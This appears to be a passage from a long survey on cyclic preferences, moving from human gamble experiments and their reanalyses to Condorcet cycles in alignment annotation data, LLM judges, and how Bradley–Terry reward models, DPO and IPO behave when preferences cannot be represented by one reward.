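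One student in the Illinois experiment may really have had cyclic preferences. Among the four gambles with the largest prizes, this student chose the gamble with the larger prize 80% to 90% of the time on neighbouring pairs, but only 20% of the time on the most distant pair. The complete cycle occurred in 12 of the 20 repetitions. Birnbaum calculates that a mixture of transitive rankings with independent answers would have less than a 1% chance of producing that many cycles. The result may still be a coincidence, because there are five ways to pick four gambles out of five.

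Whether or not these cycles are real, Birnbaum doubts that a lexicographic semiorder causes them. Birnbaum and Gutierrez offered people a choice between a 5% chance of $4.25 and otherwise $3.25, and a 5% chance of $7.25 and otherwise $1.25. About 95% preferred the first gamble. When the chance of the larger amount rose to 95% in both gambles, only 7% did. Someone who compares one attribute at a time should choose the same gamble both times, because the probabilities in the two gambles are always equal. Birnbaum (2010) tested three such predictions and found few people whose choices fit any lexicographic semiorder. Birnbaum suggests that the few real cycles may instead come from participants failing to see small differences. If two discs with slightly different black areas look identical, a participant may treat the two chances as equal while otherwise following a transitive rule.

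*Risky decision making* lists three attempts to replicate Tversky's pattern that failed, including the experiment at Illinois and the one by Birnbaum and Gutierrez.

### Later tests of the same data

Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober (2014), in *Transitive in our preferences, but transitive in different ways*, replaced significance tests with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor measures how many times more probable the data are under one model than under another, averaged over the choice rates each model permits. They compared each transitivity condition with a model that permits any choice rates, and found much more evidence of cycles among Tversky's eight participants than had appeared under the earlier corrections.

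*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) repeated the significance tests with more accurate methods than Iverson and Falmagne had. The table shows how many of the same eight people violated each condition in each analysis.

| Analysis | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky, original test | 5 of 8 | Not tested |
| Iverson and Falmagne, corrected test | 1 of 8 | Not tested |
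| Regenwetter and colleagues, significance test | Not tested | 1 of 8 |
| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober, Bayes factors | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Ranyard and colleagues, significance test | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

The two kinds of test disagree because a significance test rejects transitivity only if even the best-fitting transitive rates fit poorly, while a Bayes factor also counts against a model if most of the rates it permits fit poorly. For one participant, Ranyard and colleagues found that weak stochastic transitivity passed the significance test (p = 0.10), although the data were about 33 times more probable under the unconstrained model. That participant's choices were also compatible with a mixture of transitive rankings, so the three participants who fail the triangle inequality by Bayes factors are stronger evidence of cycles than the three who fail only weak stochastic transitivity.

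The method also greatly affects how many people are classified as intransitive in other data. Kalenscher and colleagues studied the brain activity of 30 people choosing between similar gambles, and used their own index to classify 18 of them (60%) as intransitive. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, reanalysed the choices with Bayes factors. A model that permits cycles was best for seven people (23%) and a transitive model for 14 (47%), while the evidence was too weak to classify the other nine (30%).

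Ranyard and colleagues went further and fitted Tversky's two mechanisms to the original data and four replications. In their simplified additive difference model, the log-odds of choosing the larger prize change by a fixed amount with each step between the gambles. For the participant who chose a over e only 15% of the time, the best fit was

log-odds = 2.52 − 0.98 × (number of steps).

The first two rows below show this formula's predictions and the participant's average choice rates. The last row shows what Bradley–Terry would predict if every one-step rate were 82%.

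| Steps between the gambles | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger prize chosen, predicted | 82% | 64% | 40% | 20% |
| Larger prize chosen, observed | 81% | 65% | 43% | 15% |
| Bradley–Terry prediction | 82% | 96% | 99% | Over 99% |

Under Bradley–Terry, a preference for the larger prize between neighbours must become stronger between distant gambles. This participant's preference weakened and then reversed.

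In the competing threshold model, the choice rate was constant up to some number of steps and then jumped to a different constant. Across the five experiments, a version of one of the two models that violates weak stochastic transitivity fitted best for 34 of 116 people (29%), according to significance tests. Bayes factors strongly supported such a version for 41 people (35%).

The total of 116 includes 26 people whom Tversky and Montgomery, who ran one of the replications, screened out and never tested further, and 13 whom they selected because they seemed likely to have cycles. In the three experiments that tested everyone, the shares are 24 of 77 (31%) by significance tests and 31 of 77 (40%) by Bayes factors.

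Some of these people could still have changing transitive rankings. When Ranyard and colleagues compared all the models at once, a model that violated both weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality had the most support for 26 of the 116 (22%), or 19 of the 77 (25%). Neither a fixed ranking with occasional errors nor a changing ranking without errors can explain such choices. A changing ranking with errors still might, but the comparison did not include the true-and-error model.

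The best evidence that the cycles are stable comes from predicting them. Ranyard and colleagues used one set of a person's choices to predict whether another set would violate weak stochastic transitivity, as Tversky had done with the preliminary session. A model with such a violation fitted best for 19 of the 29 people predicted to show one (66%), but for only four of the other 31 (13%). Random error would not produce such a difference. But the prediction worked poorly in the Illinois data, where it was right for two of six people.

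The additive difference model described the cycles better than the threshold model. It fit significantly better for 23 of the 34 people, while the threshold model fit significantly better for only two. This agrees with Birnbaum's evidence against lexicographic semiorders, although Ranyard and colleagues are much more confident than Birnbaum that the cycles exist. They do not expect their simplified model to apply beyond Tversky's gambles.

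### Evidence from response times

All of these analyses infer preferences from how often people choose each option, which requires an assumption about the noise in their choices. Someone who chooses A over B 60% of the time might still value B more on average, if they often feel a weak pull towards A and occasionally a strong pull towards B. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) used response times to rule this out.

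People usually decide faster when one option seems much better than the other. If stronger impulses lead to faster answers, response times show how strong the impulses were. Suppose a person chose A more often than B among the answers given within any time limit. Then, above any given strength, impulses towards A are more common than impulses towards B, so the person must value A more on average, whatever the shape of the noise.

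The researcher can apply the same test to B and C, and to C and A, without assuming that the three results are consistent with one another. If each option has a value on every occasion, even a value that changes between occasions, the differences A − B, B − C and C − A always add up to zero. Their averages therefore also add up to zero and cannot all be positive. So neither ordinary noise nor changing transitive values can explain a cycle that passes the test on all three pairs.

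Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found cycles of this kind and concluded that no model combining transitive preferences with noisy choices could explain them. Their conclusion assumes that people choose faster when their preference is stronger. If someone answers quickly out of habit or inattention, the test could wrongly count that answer as a strong preference.

### How common the cycles are

Researchers on different sides of the dispute have moved closer together. Birnbaum, who attributes most apparent cycles to error, suspects that the cycles Tversky reported in a minority of participants may have been real. Regenwetter saw little evidence of cycles in 2011 but co-authored the reanalysis in which seven of Kalenscher's 30 participants best fitted a model that permits them.

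Estimates of how many people have cyclic preferences, among those not selected in advance, range from about 1% in the study by Birnbaum and Gutierrez to 40% in the Bayesian analysis by Ranyard and colleagues. These figures are not directly comparable, because the lower one covers a single triple of gambles and removes estimated errors, while the higher one includes anyone whose best-supported model violates weak stochastic transitivity in at least one of ten triples.

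Nearly all of this evidence comes from gambles designed to produce cycles, with the prize falling in small, equal steps as the chance of winning rises. Tversky wanted to know whether anyone could produce reliable cycles, and did not try to measure how common they are in ordinary choices. Stable individual cycles therefore seem to occur in a minority of people, mostly when the options are designed to produce them.

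## Cycles that arise when judgments are pooled, and how often alignment data show them

Alignment datasets combine the choices of many annotators, so a reward model can face a cycle even if every annotator's preferences are transitive.

### Three annotators, or three criteria

Suppose three annotators rank three responses to the same prompt.

- Ana ranks them A, B, C.
- Ben ranks them B, C, A.
- Cal ranks them C, A, B.

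These are the rankings Jim's advisor followed on her three teaching days, so majorities of two to one again prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This pattern is called a Condorcet cycle, after the French theorist who described the voting paradox in 1785.

More data would not remove this cycle. If a third of a large population holds each ranking, extra votes only make it more certain that two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Collecting full rankings, as InstructGPT's developers did, prevents cycles within one annotator's answers, but the cycle can reappear when developers pool comparisons from different annotators.

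One person can produce the same cycle by choosing, in each pair, the response that is better on most criteria. For the earlier reader, the three responses rank A, B, C on accuracy, B, C, A on clarity, and C, A, B on brevity, which are the same rankings that Ana, Ben and Cal gave. If the reader added up the scores instead, each response would total 6 and all three would tie.

A person can also switch criteria from one pair to the next. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) describes an annotator who finds sentence A more grammatical than B, B more grammatical than C, and C more grammatical than A, because the annotator does not judge all three by the same criteria. An instruction to pick "the better response" lets annotators switch criteria even more freely than a question about grammar does.

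### When some reward agrees with every majority

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) studied rewards that score the majority-preferred response higher in every pair, by any margin. They proved that if no pair is exactly tied, such a reward exists if and only if the responses contain no Condorcet cycle.

We have already seen that a cycle rules out every reward. To see why a reward exists when there is no cycle, we can build one:

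1. Start with any response, move to one that a majority prefers to it, and keep going in the same way.
2. Without a cycle, this path never returns to an earlier response, so it stops at a response that beats all the others.
3. Give that response the highest reward, remove it, and repeat with the rest.

Checking every set of three responses is enough to tell whether there are any cycles. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle, and if A beats C, then A, C and D form one. Liu and colleagues used the same argument to prove that every longer cycle contains a cycle of three.

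Preference data can be free of Condorcet cycles and still not fit the Bradley–Terry model, which is much stricter. There can also be a clear winner even when the data contain a cycle. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses beat one another in a circle with 51% to 54% of the vote, but a fourth response beats all three. The fourth is the clear best choice, although no reward function fits all of these preferences.

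### How likely cycles are if rankings are random

Three responses can be ranked in six ways. Liu and colleagues simulated populations in which every way of dividing people among the six rankings was equally likely. About 6% of these populations had a cycle.

The chance of at least one cycle rises quickly with the number of responses. Suppose three labelers each rank the responses completely at random. For any three responses, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations of rankings, and 12 of them, or one in 18, produce a cycle. Thirty responses contain 4,060 sets of three, so we would expect about 226 cycles. We can get a lower bound on the chance of at least one cycle by dividing the 30 responses into ten non-overlapping sets of three. The chance that at least one of these ten sets is cyclic is 1 − (17/18)¹⁰, or 44%, so the chance across all 4,060 sets is at least that high. With 300 responses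 and 100 non-overlapping sets, the lower bound rises to 99.7%.

Liu and colleagues proved a general version of this result. With n responses and at least three labelers, the probability of a cycle is at least

1 − c₁ exp(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. They then extended it to the Luce model, which allows some responses to be better than others. Each response has a positive weight. A labeler picks the top response with probability proportional to its weight, picks the next from those that remain in the same way, and continues to the end. The bound keeps the same form as long as the weights stay within fixed limits, although the constants now depend on those limits and on the number of labelers. Liu and colleagues conclude that reward-based methods such as RLHF cannot fully align a model with human preferences.

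That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that labelers draw their rankings independently from one distribution. Under the Luce model, the probability that a labeler ranks A above B is A's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the logarithm of the weight as the reward. The population in the theorem therefore fits Bradley–Terry perfectly, and when the weights differ, the cycles come from asking a small panel about many responses. If three responses have weights of 4, 2 and 1, a panel of three labelers has a cyclic majority 2.5% of the time, and a panel of 101 has one less than 0.1% of the time. Adding labelers fails to help only when the weights are equal, because the population is then evenly split on every pair and chance decides each majority.

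Real rankings are also correlated, since people often share reasons for liking a response. Some kinds of correlation make cycles impossible. If more than half of the labelers share a ranking, the majority vote on every pair follows that ranking. Cycles also cannot occur if labelers disagree only about the best length and like a response less the further it is from that length. Nobody then ranks a medium response below both a short one and a long one, so anyone who prefers the short response to the medium one also prefers the medium one to the long one. If those people are a majority, the majority ranks the short response first, the medium one second and the long one third, which is not a cycle. The same argument applies if a majority prefers the long response to the medium one.

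Other kinds of correlation make cycles certain. If voters split into three equal blocs, one with Ana's ranking, one with Ben's and one with Cal's, the result is a cycle however many people vote.

One human dataset looks closer to the first case. In the Moral Machine experiment, people chose which of two groups a runaway car should hit. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* fitted a mixture of rankings to these votes and found three, with shares of 59%, 26% and 15%. The largest group tended to save children and pregnant women, and the second tended to save doctors and executives. Because the largest group is a majority, the pooled votes would have no cycles if it followed its ranking without error. The fitted rankings allow for noise, so the votes could still contain cycles, but the split is far from three equal blocs. We therefore can't use the theorem to work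 out how common cycles are in alignment data, and have to measure them instead.

### How many cycles to expect from noise

Counting cycles is not enough, because careless answers produce them too. Someone who answers by flipping a coin will, on average, produce cycles in a quarter of all triples.

Smaller amounts of noise also matter. Suppose a person's true ranking is A, B, C and each answer is wrong with probability e. A mistake on A and C alone creates one of the two cycles, with probability e(1 − e)². Mistakes on both of the other pairs create the opposite cycle, with probability e²(1 − e). The total is

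P(cycle) = e(1 − e).

If a person has transitive preferences but an error rate of 10% on every pair, their answers form cycles in 9% of triples. When a person with error rate e answers the same question twice, the chance of two different answers is 2e(1 − e), as in Birnbaum's true-and-error model, or 18% in this example. A transitive person with the same error rate on every pair should therefore produce cycles half as often as they change their answers.

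*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested how consistently annotators repeat their judgments. Ten participants compared pairs of chatbot responses and judged the same pairs again three days later, with their earlier choices hidden. They favored the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. If we treat every change as random error, 68.0% agreement implies an error rate of 20%. At that rate, an annotator with perfectly transitive preferences would produce cycles in 16% of triples. The sample is small, and some participants may have moved to "about the same" without reversing their preference. Still, a cycle rate in the teens would not be surprising even if nobody had cyclic preferences.

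### What human votes show

The most direct measurement would have the same annotator compare every pair among several responses, preferably twice. A limited search found no study that did this with language model responses. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* comes closest because it uses triples of one annotator's choices to measure consistency. But it treats cycles as a fault in the annotation, which assumes the annotator used fixed criteria throughout.

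Some large datasets include comparisons that cannot reveal a cycle, even if people's preferences contain one. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury collected 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions. One of their three sources infers preferences from online forums such as Reddit. It counts a later comment as preferred to an earlier one if the later comment has the higher score. Because the preferred comment always has the higher score, these pairs cannot form a cycle.

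The best available test uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a public platform where users compare answers from two language models. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, started with 57,477 comparisons between 64 models. After dropping ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, Xing kept the largest connected group, which had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. It takes 31 pairs to connect 32 models and fix their rewards, so the other 43 can be used to test whether the log-odds are additive.

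Xing divided the observed log-odds into a part that rewards can reproduce and a cyclic part that they cannot. Suppose the log-odds of A over B, B over C and A over C are all 1, although Bradley–Terry would require the last to be 2. With equal numbers of votes, the best-fitting rewards give 2/3, 2/3 and 4/3, each off by 1/3. The squared errors add up to 1/3 and the squared log-odds to 3, so the cyclic share is 11%, even though the majorities rank the responses A, B, C without a cycle.

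In the Arena data, the cyclic share was 4.2%. To estimate how much of that share could be due to noise, Xing fitted Bradley–Terry to the votes and used it to simulate 2,000 datasets with the same number of votes for each pair as the real data. The simulated datasets had an average cyclic share of 2.5%, and only 5% of them exceeded 3.5%. A test based on the cyclic share rejected Bradley–Terry (p = 0.008), as did a second test based on overall fit (p = 0.007).

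The departure is small. After correcting for noise, Xing estimates that the best Bradley–Terry fit loses about 0.0013 bits of information per comparison, where a fair coin flip carries one bit. The result also depends on how ties are treated, which made up 31% of all comparisons. Counting each tie as half a win for each model weakened the evidence to p = 0.06, and the result was no longer significant when Xing also included pairs with few votes. The excess of cycles was largest for coding prompts, with a cyclic share of 8.1% against an expected 4.5%, but there were too few coding votes to rule out chance (p = 0.088). Maths prompts showed no excess.

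Pooling could explain the whole result. The Arena test gives each model one reward across all users and prompts, whereas a reward model scores individual responses to a given prompt. Suppose that on half the prompts, model A's reward is 3 higher than those of B and C, which are equal, and on the other half, A and B have equal rewards, 3 higher than C's. Bradley–Terry then holds exactly within each half. But the pooled win rates are 73% for A over B, 73% for B over C and 95% for A over C, while Bradley–Terry would predict 88% for the last pair from the first two. Xing notes this problem and adds that the analysis covers only the pairs that the platform chose to sample.

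Xing favors uneven attention as the explanation. If voters miss important differences between some models but notice them between others, the log-odds no longer reflect the reward gaps on a single scale. Uneven attention alone would break the additive rule without reversing any majority, so it could not create a Condorcet cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Similarity between models may also affect the votes. The test rejects Bradley–Terry for pooled votes on models, but it doesn't show a Condorcet cycle for any set of responses.

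### Language models as judges

Researchers have measured cycles more directly in language models that stand in for human annotators, since a model can cheaply compare every pair. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo to compare answers from three models to each instruction in the AlpacaEval benchmark. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, twice per order, and the researchers averaged the results. The table shows how often the three preferences violated transitivity, grouped by the quality gap between the first and second models and between the second and third.

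| First and second model | Second and third model | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far apart | Far apart | 3.98% | 21.37% |
| Far apart | Close | 5.96% | 22.48% |
| Close | Far apart | 3.98% | 22.86% |
| Close | Close | 8.45% | 20.87% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's violation rates are close to the 25% that coin flips would give. Its choices depended on the order of the answers for more than 96% of instructions, so the violations are probably weak evidence about the quality of the answers. A transitive judge that made random errors in 4% to 9% of comparisons would produce the same rates as GPT-4-Turbo. But random error and answer order may not explain all the violations, because Xu and colleagues still found some on instructions where changing the order never changed GPT-4-Turbo's choice. Asking the judge to reason step by step made it less sensitive to order but increased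 the number of violations.

Xu and colleagues found cycles in GPT-4-Turbo's preferences on individual instructions, but when they averaged those preferences over all instructions, they found no cycle among 20 models. Pooling can create cycles, as it does with Ana, Ben and Cal, but here it hid them. The averages still didn't fit Bradley–Terry exactly. GPT-4-Turbo, which was both the judge and one of the models compared, tied with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. Bradley–Terry would predict the same rate for GPT-4-Turbo against Claude 3 Opus, but the observed rate was 72%.

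Jahan and colleagues tested newer judges on long answers and found violations of transitivity in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. They asked each judge every question three times and used the majority answer. These rates may not be comparable with those of Xu and colleagues, because Jahan and colleagues classify a case as untestable if B beats both A and C, since no answer about A and C could then complete a cycle. If they left these cases out of the total, coin flips would produce cycles in at least a third of the remaining cases, compared with a quarter of all cases. The judges also agreed with the human choices less than 70% of the time, so their cycles are poor evidence of how often people's preferences are cyclic.

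A test that allows for noise found far fewer violations, though in a different task. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) had ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 choose between gambles like Tversky's. They varied the wording, the order and the random seed, collected 60,000 choices, and calculated 600 Bayes factors. Only 11 gave substantial evidence against transitivity, ten of them against a mixture of transitive rankings and one against weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from chat or instruction-tuned versions, seven of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Song and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning played a part but could not establish the cause.

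### Several rankings inside one model

A single language model can behave like Ana, Ben and Cal if it follows different rankings on different occasions. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tested this idea on seven open-weight models. Each model compared every pair among 50 items in four tasks: choosing the funnier joke, deciding whom a runaway car should hit, picking the larger city, and picking the isotope with the longer half-life. The comparisons used four wordings and both orders of each pair. In the car dilemmas, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman over the athlete.

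The researchers then fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, each with its own rewards, and allowed some answers to be random. They hid all comparisons for a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. In most cases, the mixture predicted the hidden choices at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and half-lives. For the car dilemmas, the estimated number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, counting rankings with a small share as less than one. The estimate of 4.9 is uncertain because in simulations the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five.

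A better prediction doesn't prove that a model contains several rankings. The researchers acknowledge that errors shared across comparisons could produce the same pattern, and they have no independent evidence for the rankings they inferred. The rankings may not represent different values either, because they appeared in tasks with a correct answer. Denver was third by population among the 50 cities in two of the rankings inferred for DeepSeek-R1 14B, but 41st in the most common one. It is the 19th-largest city in the United States. Triples that included Denver violated strong stochastic transitivity 13.8% of the time, compared with 5.7% for the whole dataset.

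## What a single reward does with preferences it cannot represent

Suppose people choose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and C over A 90% of the time. No rewards can reproduce these choices. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model still produces rewards, but they depend on how often each pair appears in the data.

### When the choice of pairs decides the ranking

If every pair is equally common, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward, because each usually beats one of the others and usually loses to the other. It therefore predicts an even chance for every pair, and its average loss is 0.69. A model that could predict 90% for each pair would reach 0.33. More comparisons in the same proportions would not close this gap.

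Now suppose the dataset contains ten times as many comparisons of A and B as of each other pair. The best-fitting rewards become about 0.83 for A, 0 for C and −0.83 for B.

| Pair | Observed rate | Prediction, equal sampling | Prediction, A–B ten times as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 50% | 84% |
| B over C | 90% | 50% | 30% |
| C over A | 90% | 50% | 30% |

The reward fits the common pair well and the two rare pairs badly. A ranks first, although people choose C over A 90% of the time. The average loss on the training data falls to 0.47, but if we weight the three pairs equally, it is 0.85, which is worse than predicting 50% for every pair. If we had collected extra comparisons of B and C instead, B would rank first, and with extra comparisons of C and A, C would rank first.

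The policy follows this ranking. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.5, the best policy produces A 82% of the time. DPO has the same problem. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) proved in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that RLHF and DPO have the same best policy even when preferences do not fit Bradley–Terry, as long as the best-fitting rewards are finite.

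When preferences fit Bradley–Terry exactly, the rewards can match the rate at which people prefer one response to another for every pair, so extra comparisons of one pair do not change the best fit. According to *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), this is the only case in which DPO's solution does not depend on which responses the developers sample.

The effect can build up when developers use the latest policy to generate each new round of training responses. In the 90% cycle, a policy that mostly produces A fills the next dataset with comparisons against A, which C usually wins. The next policy therefore favors C, the one after that favors B, and then A returns. Chen and colleagues proved that training can oscillate in this way when updates are large and most responses come from the current policy. They also found settings that guarantee convergence. Their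 simulations used preferences built from human ratings, but updated the probabilities of four responses directly instead of training a language model.

### Separating the transitive part from the cyclic part

Xing separated the cyclic part of the Arena votes with a method from *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008). Jiang, Lim and colleagues designed it for incomplete data such as film ratings. Suppose the log-odds are 2 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 0 for C over A, so that the first option in each pair wins 88%, 73% and 50% of the time.

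1. Add the log-odds around the loop: 2 + 1 + 0 = 3. Reward differences around a loop always add up to 0, so rewards cannot explain this total.
2. Divide the total equally among the three pairs. The cyclic part is 1 on each pair.
3. Subtract the cyclic part. This leaves 1, 0 and −1, which rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B and C reproduce exactly.

With equal weights, this is the least-squares solution, and the squares of the two parts add up to the squares of the original log-odds (2 + 3 = 5), so the cyclic share is 3/5, or 60%. In the 90% example, all three log-odds are 2.2 and the cyclic share is 100%.

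The transitive part differs slightly from the Bradley–Terry fit because Bradley–Terry matches choice rates instead of log-odds. In this example, Bradley–Terry scores B 0.11 above C.

Jiang and colleagues treat the size of the cyclic part as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. They also distinguish three-option cycles from longer ones, which can occur without any three-option cycle when some pairs were never compared. If most of the inconsistency is among close competitors, the broad ranking may still be sound. Diners might not consistently rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all might still prefer the second group to the first. A standard reward model discards the cyclic part, although some newer preference models keep it.

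A cycle can also be hidden when a reward model treats different responses as the same. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides the loss that looks avoidable into two parts. The first arises because the model's internal representation cannot distinguish some responses, and the second because no single score fits the preferences among the responses it can distinguish. A more detailed representation reduces the first part but can increase the second by exposing more cycles.

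In experiments on joke ratings, sushi rankings and chatbot comparisons, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total loss at an intermediate level of detail. Limited data or imperfect training must be part of the reason. Cycles alone cannot explain the result, because a reward does not have to use extra detail, so adding it never worsens the best possible fit.

### Why the fit follows average win rates

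The slope of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to a response's reward depends on the gap between that response's predicted and actual average win rates, so at the best fit this gap is zero for every response. When all pairs are equally common, a response with a higher reward also has a higher predicted average win rate, so the fitted rewards rank responses by their actual average win rates.

In voting theory, ranking options in this way is called the Borda count. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace parts of the result to Bradley and Terry's paper and to earlier work by Zermelo. The result assumes that each response can receive any reward, independently of the others.

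The Borda count can override a clear majority. Suppose twenty labelers rank three responses:

- Ten rank them A, B, C.
- Nine rank them B, C, A.
- One ranks them A, C, B.

Eleven of the twenty put A first, so A beats B and C with 55% of the vote, while B beats C with 95%. A's average win rate is 55% and B's is 70%, so the fit ranks B first, with a reward 0.44 higher than A's. It predicts that 61% of people choose B over A, but only 45% do.

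If the developers had never included C, the fit would have ranked A above B. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models often generate many near-copies of the same answer, and each copy counts as another opponent. Adding more paraphrases of C would raise B's average win rate further. The researchers describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbors, but the developers must then decide what counts as close.

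Developers can also reduce the votes on each pair to one majority label before fitting, which many already do. The fit then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, a method called the Copeland rule. A wins two contests, B one and C none, so A comes first. With one label per pair, collecting ten times as many votes on one pair no longer gives it ten times the weight.

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi et al., 2025) compares the two approaches using four standard properties from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. The results below assume that everyone ranks all the responses, every pair counts equally, and each response can receive any reward.

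| Property | What it requires | Fit to all votes | Fit to majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality, or unanimity | If everyone prefers one response to another, it ranks higher | Holds | Holds |
| Majority consistency | If more than half of people put the same response first, it ranks first | Fails | Holds |
| Condorcet consistency | If one response beats every other by majority, it ranks first | Fails | Holds |
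| Pairwise majority consistency | If majority choices form a ranking, the fit returns that ranking | Fails | Holds |

A drawback of majority labels is that they discard the size of each majority. Another point in favor of the Borda count is that nine of the twenty labelers rank A last, but only one ranks B last. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count tends to favor compromise responses that few people strongly dislike, although critics object that it can reward bland responses.

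Neither method necessarily chooses the response that people value most on average. Suppose 70% of people value A over B by 1 unit and 30% value B over A by 3 units, and each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model. People then choose A 53% of the time, although B has the higher average value. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang studied the ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value of the trained policy. They found that this ratio has no upper bound for some ways of sampling pairs when RLHF or DPO limits the policy's distance from the reference policy.

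### When a reward model breaks even unanimity

In practice, reward models compute all rewards with the same parameters, so changing one response's reward changes others. The model can then violate unanimity by scoring one response above another that every annotator prefers.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) simulated two groups of voters who scored six options using the same two features but weighted them differently. The weights of the larger group, 60% of the voters, would have satisfied both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. A Bradley–Terry reward based on the same two features violated both properties in all thirty runs with 2,000 comparisons per pair. A method based on the Copeland rule is designed to satisfy both, but its top choice was no better for the smaller group.

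Uneven sampling can cause a similar failure even if everyone agrees and Bradley–Terry describes their choices perfectly. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) considers three responses with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0 and a policy with one adjustable parameter. Raising the parameter makes the first response more likely and the second less likely. Comparisons between the first and third responses push the parameter up, and all other comparisons push it down. If the first and third are compared about four times as often as each of the other pairs, the parameter rises and the best response becomes the least likely. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO instead improved the policy's average reward. A large language model is far more flexible than this policy, so the example shows only that the failure is possible.

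### Preferences close to certainty

Bradley–Terry also works poorly when people almost always agree. If everyone chooses A over B, the log-odds are infinite, so no finite reward gap can represent the preference. Azar and colleagues showed that DPO then drives the probability of B to zero whatever the value of β, so the penalty for moving away from the reference policy stops working.

Small samples often make preferences look unanimous. If people choose A over B 80% of the time, three voters will all choose A about half the time. When each pair has only one vote, the observed rate is always 0% or 100%. Standard RLHF is less vulnerable to this in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise.

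Azar and colleagues proposed IPO to solve this problem. Its objective replaces log-odds with the policy's average win rate against the responses in the dataset, and keeps the usual KL penalty. A win rate can't exceed 1, so β still has an effect. If A always beats B and the reference policy is uniform, the best IPO policy produces A with probability σ(1/(2β)). This is 62% for β = 1 and 99% for β = 0.1, while DPO goes to 100% in both cases.

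They also compared the methods on four responses. The first beat the second 99% of the time, the second beat the third 75%, the third beat the first 75%, and the fourth beat each of the others 75%. With β = 0.1, IPO favored the fourth response but DPO favored the first, which Azar and colleagues attribute to its 99% win rate over the second. But the first response wins only about 50% of its comparisons on average and the fourth wins 75%, so with equal sampling a Bradley–Terry fit also ranks the fourth first. Something else in training, such as sampling noise, probably caused DPO's choice.

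IPO has the same problems, because it also ranks responses by average win rate. In the example with twenty labelers, it would choose B over the majority favorite A under equal sampling. In the 90% cycle, if A and B each appear ten times as often as C, IPO ranks A first and B last, as the Bradley–Terry fit does. Chen and colleagues proved that no fixed way of sampling responses makes IPO always rank a majority winner first. For some transitive preferences, changing the sampling can move the best response to any position except last.

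Strong preferences also make predictions about other pairs unstable, even when Bradley–Terry holds. Suppose responses A and B both nearly always beat a poor response C, but nobody has compared A with B. The model then predicts how A would fare against B from how often each beats C. If people choose B over C 98% of the time and A over C 98.01% of the time, Bradley–Terry predicts that they choose A over B about 50% of the time. If the rate for A over C rises to 99.99%, the prediction jumps to 99.5%.

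This example comes from Xu and Kankanhalli's *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2025), although they give the second prediction as 96%, which does not match their formula. They also show that the prediction can change more than 20 times as fast as the rate for A over C only if the rate for B over C is above 95% or below 5%. Sun and colleagues found a related effect in reward models, where errors in estimated reward gaps grow as choices approach certainty. They recommend comparing responses of similar quality.

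### Conditions under which the fit still works

Xiao and colleagues argue that RLHF works well in practice, despite violating most of the properties in the table, because developers usually pay for only one label per comparison. They proved that the fitted reward satisfies Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency if every pair of responses to a prompt has exactly one label and each response can receive any reward. This holds even if the labels come from different people and form cycles. With one label per pair, a response's average win rate depends only on how many comparisons it won, so the Borda count and the Copeland rule give the same ranking.

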